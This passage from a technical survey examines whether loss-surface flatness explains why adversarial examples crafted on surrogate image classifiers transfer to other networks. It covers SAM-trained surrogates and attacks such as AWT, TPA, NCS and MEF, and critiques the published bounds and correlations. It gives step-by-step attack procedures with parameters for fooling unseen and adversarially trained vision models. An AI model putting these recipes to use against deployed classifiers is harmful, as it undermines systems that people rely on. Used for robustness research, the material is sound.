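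Across all the surrogates, success correlated more strongly with gradient similarity than with smoothness in 22 of 24 combinations of target and budget. On CIFAR-10, smoothness became more important as the budget grew. For DenseNet-121, raising the budget from 4 to 16 increased the correlation between smoothness and success from 0.42 to 0.70, while the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.88 to 0.59. The gradient at the clean image is a good guide for a small perturbation, but it stays useful for a larger one only if the loss surface is smooth.

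They also suggest that LGV gained so little from SAM because ordinary training at a high learning rate probably carries the weights out of the region that SAM had found. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4, attacks crafted on a SAM-trained surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 76.8% of the time. Collecting LGV weights from that surrogate with ordinary SGD lowered the rate to 70.8%, but using SAM for the extra training raised it to 81.5%.

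### Self-distillation for targeted attacks

Targeted attacks leave more room for improvement. In 2024, Wu, Ou and colleagues, in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, trained a surrogate for them in three stages:

1. Copy a pretrained network and fine-tune the copy with SAM.
2. Train the original to match the copy's output probabilities, a process called distillation, and use SAM again while doing so.
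3. Multiply the weights of the convolutional layers by 0.93. This approximates averaging many copies of the network, each with a random 7% of those weights set to zero.

Training the surrogate with SAM raised the targeted success rate on Inception-v3 from 7.8% to 70.3%, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and an attack that combined MI, TI and DI. In the same setting, LGV reached 54.5% and RAP 14.4%. When the attack used six surrogates together, ViT-B/16 output the chosen label 34.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for LGV and 3.1% for the unmodified networks.

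The ablations, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, show how much each stage contributes:

| Stages used | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 63.7 | 56.2 |
| SAM fine-tuning | 29.6 | 87.7 | 79.5 |
| SAM fine-tuning and distillation | 46.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| Weight scaling | 35.0 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
| All three | 70.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 |

Shrinking the weights by 7%, which needs no training, helped about as much as fine-tuning with SAM. The tests also had no control that used ordinary training instead of SAM and kept everything else the same. LGV's results show that further training at a high learning rate can improve a surrogate by itself, so part of the gain attributed to SAM may come from the extra training.

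### From flat weights to flat inputs

SAM flattens the loss over the weights, but the argument about shifted surfaces needs flatness over the pixels. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, connect the two through a single layer that computes $Wx$. A change $\delta$ in the input adds $W\delta$ to the output, and a change $\Delta$ in the weights adds $\Delta x$. If the layer is fully connected, some weight change always has the same effect on a given input as $\delta$:

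$$\Delta=\frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},\qquad \|\Delta\|=\frac{\|W\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

For example, let $W=(1,1)$ and $x=(3,4)$. Adding 0.1 to both inputs raises the output $Wx$ by 0.2. Adding $(0.024,\,0.032)$ to the weights, a change of length 0.04, raises it by the same amount. If the loss on an image stays low for every change to the first layer's weights of length up to $\rho$, it also stays low for every input change $\delta$ with $\|W\delta\|_2\le\rho\|x\|_2$. A larger $\rho$ covers larger input changes, which may be one reason a large radius helps transfer.

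The connection is weaker in real networks. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so changing them cannot reproduce every change to the pixels. SAM also perturbs the weights for a whole batch of images at once. It keeps the loss low around clean images, while the attacker needs the loss to stay high around adversarial ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured curvature over the pixels and found that SAM reduced it, but much less than penalties on the input gradients did, especially on CIFAR-10.

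*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 across images between the length of the loss gradient over the pixels and its length over the weights. This is weaker evidence for a link than it seems, because with cross-entropy both gradients contain the same factor, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. That factor is close to zero for an image the network classifies confidently and correctly, and large for one it gets wrong. The two lengths would therefore tend to rise and fall together across images even if flattening the loss over the weights did not flatten it over the pixels.

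### Changing the surrogate during the attack

Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT), the attack that Chen, Feng and colleagues built on this link, adjusts the surrogate to each image and needs no training data. It adds a weight update to every step of an attack like PGN:

1. Add the surrogate's loss on the clean image $x$ to its loss on the current adversarial image $x_t$, giving $J(x_t,y)+J(x,y)$.
2. Take one SAM step on the weights to lower this sum.
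3. Compute PGN's averaged gradient on the adjusted surrogate and move the pixels to raise the loss.

So the surrogate learns to resist the current perturbation while the attacker looks for a stronger one. After the last step, the attacker restores the original weights. The weight update adds only a few gradient evaluations to each step.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AWT's average success rate on nine transformers was 61.7% and PGN's was 52.9%. With ResNet-101, the rates were 69.5% and 64.9%. AWT uses the same kind of pixel update as PGN, so most of the difference probably comes from adjusting the weights. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SAM from that of simply training the surrogate to classify the adversarial image correctly. RAP scored lower than MI on all nine transformers with both surrogates. It had clearly beaten MI on transformers in Ge and colleagues' tests, so the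 settings here may not have suited it.

### SAM-trained networks as targets

Flatness can also make a network harder to attack. Zhang, He and colleagues trained networks with SAM on clean images only and ran white-box attacks on them. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where the attack could change the image by a total length of at most 32/255, or about 0.13:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
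|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, at most 1 per pixel | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial, at most 8 per pixel | 58.3 | 52.4 |

SAM more than doubled accuracy under attack and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Even very mild adversarial training gave far more protection, but it lowered clean accuracy by about four points. SAM helped less for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose only from 39.6% to 42.0%. All these perturbations are much smaller than those used in transfer attacks, where a budget of 16 per pixel allows a change of length 3.5 on images of this size, nearly 28 times as long.

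A simple model suggests why SAM protects less than adversarial training. It has one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $n$ fragile features, each with an average of only $\eta$ in the direction of the label and a variance of 1. Let $R$ be the weight a linear classifier puts on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the fragile ones. For a small radius $\rho$, the three kinds of training give

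$$R_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,R_{\text{ordinary}},\qquad R_{\text{SAM}}\approx\Big(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\Big)R_{\text{ordinary}}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, adversarial training at $\epsilon=0.05$ doubles the relative weight on the robust feature, while SAM with a radius of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. By the same formula, SAM would need a radius of about 1.2 to double it, which is well outside the range where the approximation holds.

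## Does flatness cause transfer? Bounds and evidence, 2021 to 2025

Attacks that search for flat maxima usually transfer better than MI-FGSM, and so do ordinary attacks on surrogates trained with SAM. These methods change several things at once, so their success does not show that flatness is the cause. Since 2021 several groups have tried to settle the question with theorems, and one concluded that flat adversarial examples need not transfer better. Their argument shows only that a small gradient at the adversarial example is not enough for better transfer, and the attack they based on it still searches for flat neighbourhoods. Across attacks, flatter examples tend to transfer better, but the measurements don't rule out other explanations.

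### Smooth networks and similar gradients

*TRS* (2021) gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack on one network also succeeds on another. Both depend on gradient similarity and smoothness over the pixels, the two properties in Zhang and colleagues' later bound. Let $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the two gradients over all images and labels. A network is $\beta$-smooth if, for any two images,

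$$\|\nabla J(x_1,y)-\nabla J(x_2,y)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother network.

The lower bound has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-S_{\min}}$, where smoother networks have a larger $C$ and a smaller $k$. The upper bound is

$$P(\text{transfer})\le\frac{r_s+r_t}{\ell-RB\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\Big)-\beta R^2}$$

Here $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the average losses of the surrogate and the target on clean images, and $\ell$ is the lowest loss that either model gives to the attacker's chosen label on a clean image. $R$ is the maximum allowed length of the perturbation, and $B$ is the maximum length of any gradient.

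Reducing $\beta$, which makes the networks smoother, raises the lower bound on transfer and reduces the upper one. Smoothness therefore ties transfer more closely to gradient similarity rather than simply increasing it. Two networks with rough loss surfaces can have decision boundaries that zigzag close together while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. A perturbation that crosses one boundary then also crosses the other. Smooth networks with perpendicular gradients cannot have boundaries like this.

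Neither bound gives a useful number for ordinary networks. The paper assumes that one of the quantities inside $C$ and $k$ is small, in which case the lower bound is positive only if $S_{\min}$ exceeds 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.14 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16.

The upper bound holds only when its denominator is positive. At the usual budget of 16, the perturbation of a 299 by 299 colour image can have a length of about 32. If $\ell$ is 10 and $S_{\max}$ is zero, $B$ must be below 0.18 for the bound to hold at that length. But lowering a loss from 10 to almost zero over that distance requires a gradient of about 0.31 at some point, so the bound does not cover attacks that succeed with high confidence.

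*TRS* is a defence that trains several networks together, penalising large gradients and similarity between the networks' gradients, so that a perturbation that fools one network is less likely to fool the rest. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to about 2.6, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients was 0.0% accurate. Also penalising the gradient's size at each training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and penalising it at the steepest point near each image instead raised accuracy to 50.5%. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, so smoothness may have helped by making each network more robust, apart from any effect on transfer between them.

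The bounds are more relevant to the choice of surrogate than to attacks such as RAP and PGN. The constant $\beta$ describes a network over all possible images, so an attacker who looks for a flat maximum on a fixed surrogate does not change it.

### A bound for the adversarial example itself

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, studied how the loss changes when an adversarial example moves from one network to the other. Let $D(x)=J_t(x,y)-J_s(x,y)$ be the target's loss minus the surrogate's. For small perturbations $\delta$, their theorem states that

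$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big]\le{}&\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]}_{\text{inherent model difference}}\\&+\underbrace{(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla J_s(x+\delta)\|^2\big]}_{\text{first-order component}}\\&+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial^2J_s(x+\delta)}{\partial x_i^2}\Big|\Big]}_{\text{second-order component}}\end{aligned}$$

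where $C$ is at most 1.

The first component measures how much the two networks' losses and gradients differ on the clean image. The attacker cannot change it once the perturbation's length is fixed. Fan and colleagues expect it to be small because both networks classify clean images well, and infer that the surrogate needs similar predictions to the target's but not a similar architecture. Their own results fit this inference poorly, since MI attacks made on a ResNet-50 fooled a WideResNet-50 90.8% of the time but a vision transformer only 43.1% of the time.

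The other two components depend on the surrogate's loss around the adversarial example where the attack ends. The first-order component is small if the loss has a gentle slope there, which they call flatness. The second-order component is small if the curvature is low, meaning that the slope changes little around that point. A point can have a gentle slope and strong curvature, so they conclude that flatness does not guarantee transfer.

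The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The probability density of natural images has an upper limit.
2. The slope of that density has an upper limit too.
3. An adversarial image is no more likely to occur naturally than the original.
4. An adversarial example has at least as high a loss on the surrogate as on the target.
5. The surrogate resembles a ResNet, with linear layers followed by ReLU units.

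The third assumption conflicts with a step in the proof that shifts the whole distribution of images by $\delta$. That step is valid only if every image receives the same perturbation, but attacks compute a separate one for each image. If $\delta$ is the same for all images, the assumption cannot hold, because a shift that lowers the distribution's density in some places must raise it in others.

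The proof also makes the same algebraic mistake twice. It applies the triangle inequality to squared lengths, which assumes that $a^2-b^2$ never exceeds $(a-b)^2$. If $a=3$ and $b=2$, then $a^2-b^2=5$ but $(a-b)^2=1$. Larger constants would repair these steps, but not the problem with $\delta$.

The theorem's second part, a guarantee for the target's loss, is false as stated. The stated inequality is $J_t^2\ge|J_s^2-K|$, where $K$ is the right-hand side of the bound. Suppose the surrogate's loss $J_s$ is 5 and the target's loss $J_t$ is 2. The squared difference is 9, so $K$ must be at least 9. If $K=9$, the right side of the inequality is 16, but $J_t^2$ is only 4.

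### Does the extra term count against flatness?

Even a correct upper bound would not show that curvature harms transfer. If $a\le b$, then $a\le b+c^2$ for every $c$, even if $a$ does not depend on $c$. Showing harm would require a lower bound on the loss difference that grows with curvature, or an experiment.

In this case the proof supports the opposite conclusion. Within any region of images that activate the same ReLU units, the logits are linear in the pixels, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. The second derivatives of $J_s$ are therefore zero or positive, and Fan and colleagues use this fact in one step. Until the end of the proof, the second-order component has a minus sign in the bound, so more curvature makes the bound smaller. They then replace the component with its absolute value, which they add instead of subtracting. This is valid because it only loosens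 the bound, but the warning about curvature comes entirely from this replacement.

They illustrate their conclusion with $f(x)=\sin(x^2)$, plotting the sizes of its first and second derivatives and the sum of the two. At the peak near $x=1.25$, the slope is zero but the second derivative has size 6.28. The sum falls to 1.28 near $x=0.81$, where the second derivative is zero, so minimising the slope does not minimise the sum. However, an attacker wants a high loss, and the function's value near $x=0.81$ is only 0.61, compared with 1 at the peak.

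The same function has another peak near $x=2.80$, and comparing the two is more informative:

| Peak | Height | Slope | Second derivative | Value 0.2 to the left | Value 0.2 to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1.25$ | 1 | 0 | −6.3 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| $x=2.80$ | 1 | 0 | −31.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The slope is zero at the top of both the wide peak and the narrow one. But if the target's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.2, the wide peak keeps most of its height at the original point, while the narrow one loses more than half. SAM and RAP measure flatness over a whole neighbourhood, so by their definition the wide peak is flat and the narrow one is sharp. The example therefore shows that a small gradient at one point is not enough for transfer. It doesn't settle whether a flat neighbourhood helps, though it illustrates why it might.

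### TPA

The attack that Fan and colleagues derived from their bound, called the Theoretically Provable Attack (TPA), penalises gradients across a neighbourhood:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;J_s(x+\delta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[\|\nabla J_s(x+\delta+\Delta)\|_2\big]$$

Each entry of $\Delta$ is drawn uniformly from $[-b, b]$. A gradient that is close to zero throughout a neighbourhood cannot change much there, so this penalty limits both the slope and the curvature.

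At each of 20 steps, TPA works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current adversarial example.
2. Draw ten random neighbours within $b=16$ per pixel and compute the gradient $g_i$ at each.
3. Move a distance $k=0.05$ uphill from each neighbour and compute a second gradient $g_i'$.
4. Step in the direction of $g-\frac{\lambda}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_i(g_i'-g_i)$, with $\lambda=5$.

TPA is close to PGN and GNP, but it penalises differences between gradients much more heavily, with a weight of $\lambda/k=100$ compared with 0.8 in GNP. It therefore puts more weight on flatness than these earlier attacks do, although it was developed from a theorem meant to cast doubt on flatness.

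On 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16, the success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 87.9 | 68.6 | 43.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |
| RAP | 95.0 | 93.8 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 51.0 |
| BSR | 97.0 | 93.6 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 56.4 |
| TPA | 99.7 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 | 72.8 |

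TPA leads in every column, with its largest margins on the transformers and the defended network. In targeted attacks it made ViT output the chosen label 13.4% of the time, against 7.3% for RAP and 0.0% for MI. BSR transforms the input by cutting the image into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them. It beat RAP on ViT by almost 20 points without seeking flat regions, so a large gain on transformers does not by itself indicate flatness.

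Tests of TPA's settings, at a budget of 8, give better evidence about the penalty. As $\lambda$ increased from 0.1 to 10, the success rate rose and then fell. The attack is an ordinary one when $\lambda$ is very small, while a very large $\lambda$ pushes it towards flat regions where the loss is too low to fool the network. Widening the neighbourhood helped until $b$ was close to 16, as expected if flatness has to extend some distance.

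Success also fell as the finite-difference step $k$ grew from 0.01 to 0.09. Ge and colleagues had found the opposite for PGN, but in their test shrinking the step also shrank the penalty. In TPA $\lambda$ stayed fixed, so the result suggests that a more accurate estimate of the penalty's gradient improves the attack. PGN also averages the ordinary gradient over its random neighbours, which accounts for much of its success. TPA uses the neighbours only in the penalty, so their contribution is harder to attribute to plain averaging. However, the penalty changes the direction of every attack step and therefore the final loss on the surrogate, which may affect transfer for reasons unrelated to flatness.

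### Flatness over diverse surrogates

Zheng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about flatness in 2025. They treat the surrogates as a sample from one distribution of networks and the targets as draws from another. In outline, their bound is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{average loss on targets}\ge{}&\text{average loss on the surrogates}-\text{sharpness}\\&-\text{complexity}-\text{model discrepancy}\end{aligned}$$

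The proof has two stages. The first generalises from the available surrogates to the distribution they were drawn from, using the same PAC-Bayes reasoning as SAM, which introduces sharpness. The second extends the result to the targets' distribution by adding the discrepancy between the two distributions.

Zheng and colleagues measure the discrepancy as, roughly, the largest difference between the average losses of the two groups of networks on any allowed perturbed image. This counts only differences that matter for adversarial examples. A standard distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance (half the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities), ignores how the networks behave. If one distribution always yields network A and the other always yields network B, the total variation distance takes its maximum value of 1, even if A and B respond almost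 identically to every image.

That choice makes the bound more sensible but leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Knowing the largest possible gap between surrogates and targets would give a guarantee for the targets almost at once, but an attacker cannot measure this gap for a target they have not seen. Flatness helps only with the first stage, which is transfer to networks similar to the surrogates. If all the surrogates are ResNets, flatness gives a reason to expect transfer to other ResNets, but transfer to a transformer depends on the gap.

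Their attack, DRAP, follows both stages. It first selects surrogates that are fooled by different adversarial examples, which should bring the surrogates closer to unknown targets. It then searches for flatness by giving each surrogate its own reverse perturbation. Zheng and colleagues report that surrogate diversity and the search for flatness each contributed to the attack's success.

The two theories disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both, like the Common Weakness theorem of Chen and colleagues, have one part that depends on flatness and another that depends on how much the networks differ. The objection to the first theory also applies to the second, because in both, flatness improves a guarantee on the target's loss, but the loss can be high without that guarantee.

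### Nine attacks compared

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, measured flatness and transfer directly. They ran nine attacks on 100 images, using ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in turn as the surrogate, and sampled 100 random points around each adversarial example. For each set of points they calculated the standard deviation of the loss and the "loss slope", which is the average change in loss divided by the distance from the centre:

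$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|J(x_i,y)-J(x_0,y)|}{\|x_i-x_0\|_2}$$

These results are for ResNet-50 and include the number of gradient evaluations the paper lists for each attack. PI is a variant of NI that looks ahead along the previous gradient, and VNI adds variance tuning to NI. NCS, the paper's own attack, searches for a high average loss with little variation.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Loss slope | Standard deviation | Average success (%) |
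|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | 0.440 | 0.4084 | 58.3 |
| NI | 10 | 0.400 | 0.4077 | 62.8 |
| PI | 10 | 0.335 | 0.4035 | 68.6 |
| EMI | 200 | 0.369 | 0.3946 | 79.1 |
| VMI | 200 | 0.349 | 0.4024 | 79.3 |
| RAP | 3,100 | 0.065 | 0.3939 | 79.6 |
| VNI | 200 | 0.318 | 0.3968 | 83.9 |
| PGN | 400 | 0.100 | 0.3940 | 89.4 |
| NCS | 200 | 0.063 | 0.3937 | 94.0 |

The rank correlation between loss slope and success was −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3, so attacks that ended in flatter regions transferred better. For the standard deviation, Qiu and colleagues report −0.92 and −1, but the correlations calculated from their figures are −0.88 and −0.95. Without RAP, PGN and NCS, which are all designed to find flat regions, the correlation between slope and success among the other six attacks is still −0.83 on ResNet-50 and −0.60 on Inception-v3, so the relation does not depend entirely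 on those three.

The relation is more uneven than the ranks show. On ResNet-50, RAP's slope was less than a fifth of VMI's or EMI's, yet the three attacks transferred almost equally well. VNI had nearly five times RAP's slope and transferred better. The highest and lowest standard deviations differ by less than 4%, which is very little to explain a 36-point gap in success.

Differences in computation could also explain why some attacks transfer better. The number of gradient evaluations has a rank correlation of 0.75 with success on ResNet-50 and 0.82 on Inception-v3. Attacks that use more evaluations often average over more neighbours, which could improve transfer by cancelling the surrogate's peculiarities and, as a side effect, lead the attack to a flatter region. The data cover only nine attacks, many of them variants of one another, so they cannot separate the effect of flatness from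 that of computation.

Qiu and colleagues used a neighbourhood with a radius of 0.5, which raises a further doubt. If this means that each pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise was about eight times the perturbation budget and would have obscured most of the image. That would explain why the standard deviations are so similar. It would also change the meaning of the loss slope. In an image of 299 by 299 pixels, such noise has a length of about 150, so the Inception-v3 slopes correspond to an average change in loss of about 45 for MI and 5 for NCS. Much of that difference could be because MI had driven the surrogate's loss higher, so it had further to fall.

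### Confident mistakes can look flat

The attacks in that comparison varied in method. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, instead followed single attacks step by step. They ran ten steps of white-box PGD on four types of convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a budget of 8, and measured the curvature of the loss over the weights of the last layer. With $w$ for these weights, $\phi$ for the features they act on and $p_j$ for the probability of class $j$, their measure of relative sharpness is

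$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$$

On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step of the attack, around when the predicted label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. Walter and colleagues call the region where such attacks end an "uncanny valley". Sharpness peaked later in adversarially trained networks, and attacks on networks trained against the largest perturbations stayed in sharp regions unless the attacks were made stronger.

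Walter, Adilova and colleagues trace the pattern to the network's confidence in a follow-up paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The sum in the formula is large when the network is undecided and zero when it gives one class a probability of 1, so their measure is low for any confident prediction, whether or not it is correct.

It also measures only curvature. In the two-class loss used earlier, $\ln(1+e^m)$, $m$ is the wrong logit's lead over the true one. At the decision boundary, $m=0$, the slope with respect to $m$ is 0.5 and the second derivative is at its maximum of 0.25. At $m=10$, the slope is almost 1 and the second derivative is below 0.0001. The loss there is steep but nearly straight, so it has almost no curvature. It still isn't flat in RAP's sense, because a nearby point downhill can have a much lower loss.

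In the same work, Walter and colleagues derived a limit on how much the loss can rise when the input changes slightly, but wrongly left out the slope term because training had reached a minimum. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, pointed out that at a minimum only the average gradient over the training set is zero, so single examples can still have steep slopes. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss rose by more than 210 times the supposed limit. When Opazo moved the features in five trained ResNets by a thousandth of their length, the omitted slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term.

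*The Uncanny Valley* did not test transfer, but its results make last-layer curvature an unlikely cause of it. A single-step white-box attack often stops on the sharp ridge, while an iterative one continues past it into the flat valley. If this kind of flatness caused transfer, iterative attacks should transfer better than single-step ones. In Dong and colleagues' test, the iterative attack I-FGSM transferred less well than single-step FGSM, although they used larger networks and images than *The Uncanny Valley* did.

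### Separating cause from correlation

A causal test would have to change flatness and keep everything else the same, so the measure of flatness matters. Rescaling a network's logits changes its measured sharpness but not its predicted labels, and Walter and colleagues used this to vary sharpness without retraining. If an attacker rescales the surrogate's logits after making an adversarial example, the image and the target's response to it stay the same. The raw value of sharpness therefore cannot be what makes an example transfer.

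Opazo found a related problem in experiments that train networks to have low relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged but can raise relative sharpness without limit. Training that penalises relative sharpness then moves two networks with identical outputs in different directions. Such experiments change both the function a network computes and the choice of weights that represents it.

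For adversarial examples, one can avoid the first problem by using the lead of the wrong logit over the true one, and measuring what fraction of that lead survives at the worst neighbour within $\rho$. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this fraction. A test could then run as follows:

1. For each image, run three versions of one attack that compute gradients at the same number of points. The first penalises steep neighbours, the second rewards them, and the third replaces the penalty's direction with a random one of equal length.
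2. Compare only examples with the same lead on the surrogate and the same total perturbation length.
3. Check that the three versions differ in the fraction of the lead that survives nearby.
4. Try the examples on targets that resemble the surrogate and on targets that do not.

If flatness causes transfer, the first version should transfer best and the second should transfer worst, and the gap between them should depend on how $\rho$ compares with the difference between the networks. If all three transfer equally well, the gains of flatness-seeking attacks must come from something else, such as averaging over neighbours or a better balance between loss and perturbation size.

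Ge and colleagues came closest to testing whether flatness causes transfer when they added the gradient penalty to existing attacks without random sampling. They did not match the examples by their loss on the surrogate or try the penalty with its sign reversed, so something other than flatness may explain part of the modest gain they found.

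## Competing definitions of flatness, 2024 to 2026

RAP measures flatness by how far the loss can fall near an adversarial example, while PGN measures it by how steep the loss is there. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several more attacks, most of which introduce a new measure of flatness or a new way of sampling the neighbourhood. The measures can rank the same examples differently, so a successful attack is weak evidence for the definition of flatness it uses. Most of these attacks also work in much the same way, by averaging gradients from points around the image.

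### Five measures of one peak

For an adversarial example $x$ and a neighbourhood of radius $\rho$, the measures now in use are:

- **Worst-case loss drop:** the largest fall in loss within the radius, $\max_{\|n\|\le\rho}[J(x)-J(x+n)]$.
- **Average loss drop:** the mean change in loss over random neighbours, $\mathbb{E}_n|J(x+n)-J(x)|$.
- **Gradient norm:** the steepest slope within the radius, $\max_{\|n\|\le\rho}\|\nabla J(x+n)\|$.
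- **Curvature:** the size of the second derivatives, often summed as the trace of the Hessian.
- **Loss along a path:** the average loss on a straight line of length $\rho$ that runs downhill from $x$.

The loss $J=-2x^2$ peaks at $x=0$. In a neighbourhood of radius $\rho=0.5$ around the peak, the loss falls to −0.5 at the edge, so the worst-case drop is 0.5. The average drop is $2\times0.5^2/3$, or about 0.17. The gradient, $-4x$, has size 2 at the edge, and the curvature has size 4 everywhere.

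Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(200x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.01. But the ripple's own gradient is $2\cos(200x)$, which can be as large as 2, and its second derivative can be as large as 400. The table compares both peaks with a smooth but narrower one, $-3x^2$:

| Measure, $\rho=0.5$ | $-2x^2$ | $-2x^2$ with ripple | $-3x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss drop | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Average loss drop | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
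| Largest gradient | 2 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Largest curvature | 4 | 404 | 6 |

By either loss drop, the rippled peak is flatter than the narrow one. By gradient or curvature, it is sharper.

If the target's loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.2, the loss the attacker achieves falls by about 0.08 with or without the ripple. But the ripple makes the peak harder to climb. About 0.2 from the peak, the smooth part of the gradient has size 0.8 and the ripple adds between −2 and 2, so the total gradient points away from the peak about 37% of the time. A large gradient may therefore mean that the surface is hard to search rather than that the example transfers badly.

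In this one-dimensional example, the average drop along a path from the top is also 0.17. On an image, the path and average measures can differ greatly because the path follows the gradient, while a random direction in the space of 268,000 pixel values typically has only about a five-hundredth of its length along the gradient.

### Two rankings of the same attacks

Qiu and colleagues measured changes in both loss and gradient for eleven attacks. Their paper first appeared in May 2024 (v1) as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. The August 2025 revision (v2) has a new theory, a modified attack called MEF, and a new title ending in *Maximin Expected Flatness*.

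In v2 they drew 128 random neighbours within 32 per pixel of each adversarial example and recorded the average change in the loss and in the gradient. These are the results for eight of the attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, next to each attack's average success on seven unseen networks. FEM is a 2023 attack designed to find adversarial examples with a high average loss around them.

| Attack | Average change in loss | Average change in gradient | Average success (%) |
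|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 50.49 | 0.53 | 77.1 |
| VMI | 29.03 | 0.49 | 79.6 |
| RAP | 15.98 | 0.45 | 77.3 |
| FEM | 12.20 | 0.55 | 91.2 |
| PGN | 2.93 | 0.37 | 89.8 |
| TPA | 2.71 | 0.18 | 69.9 |
| MEF, 10 steps | 2.20 | 0.26 | 92.8 |
| MEF, 20 steps | 2.34 | 0.10 | 96.3 |

FEM has the least stable gradient of the eleven attacks but the third-highest success rate. Across all eleven, the rank correlation with success is −0.63 for the change in loss and only −0.26 for the change in gradient. Without TPA, the correlation for loss is −0.87. These results favour the loss-based measure, though the attacks also differ in how much computation they use.

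Which examples count as flatter also depends on the radius of the neighbourhood. In v1, which apparently used a neighbourhood about four times as wide as v2's, RAP's examples were flatter than PGN's. In v2, the average change in loss around RAP's examples was more than five times that around PGN's.

### Flatness without height

TPA's examples are among the flattest in the table, yet they transfer worst. Fan and colleagues had found TPA far better than RAP, but they ran it for 20 steps and v2 ran it for ten. TPA's heavy penalty on sharpness may also have kept the loss too low to fool other networks. As an extreme case, the loss around a clean image that the surrogate classifies confidently may be almost perfectly flat, but that image is of no use to an attacker.

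Targeted attacks show this trade-off on the surrogate. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, ran several attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM made it output the chosen label 98.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for PGN. GRA, another attack that averages gradients over random neighbours, reached 67.7%, so part of the drop may come from random sampling rather than the gradient penalty. Niu and colleagues also plotted the loss around untargeted examples and found that PGN's surface was flatter than that of plain random sampling but had a lower peak.

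An attacker can reduce this problem by maximising the average loss nearby. That average equals the loss at the peak minus the average drop around it, so reducing the drop by 1 raises the average only if the loss at the peak falls by less than 1. A separate flatness penalty gives the same balance only if its coefficient is well chosen.

### Conditional sampling

The attack in v1, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), seeks a high average loss with little variation. Let $x_i$ be random neighbours of the adversarial example and let $x_i'$ be points within a small distance $\gamma$ of them. The objective is

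$$\max_{x^{adv}}\;\min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\gamma}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}\big(J(x_i',y)\big)-\lambda\,\sigma\big(J(x_i',y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss over the sampled points. Qiu and colleagues added the inner minimum because randomly chosen neighbours tend to have similar losses late in the attack, which leaves the standard deviation with little effect. Each of the ten attack steps works as follows:

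1. Draw 20 neighbours by changing every pixel value by up to 32.
2. Shift each neighbour by 2.4 per pixel, in a direction calculated from gradients saved at the previous two steps.
3. Compute one gradient at each shifted neighbour and average them.
4. Add the average to the running total of MI-FGSM and move the image.

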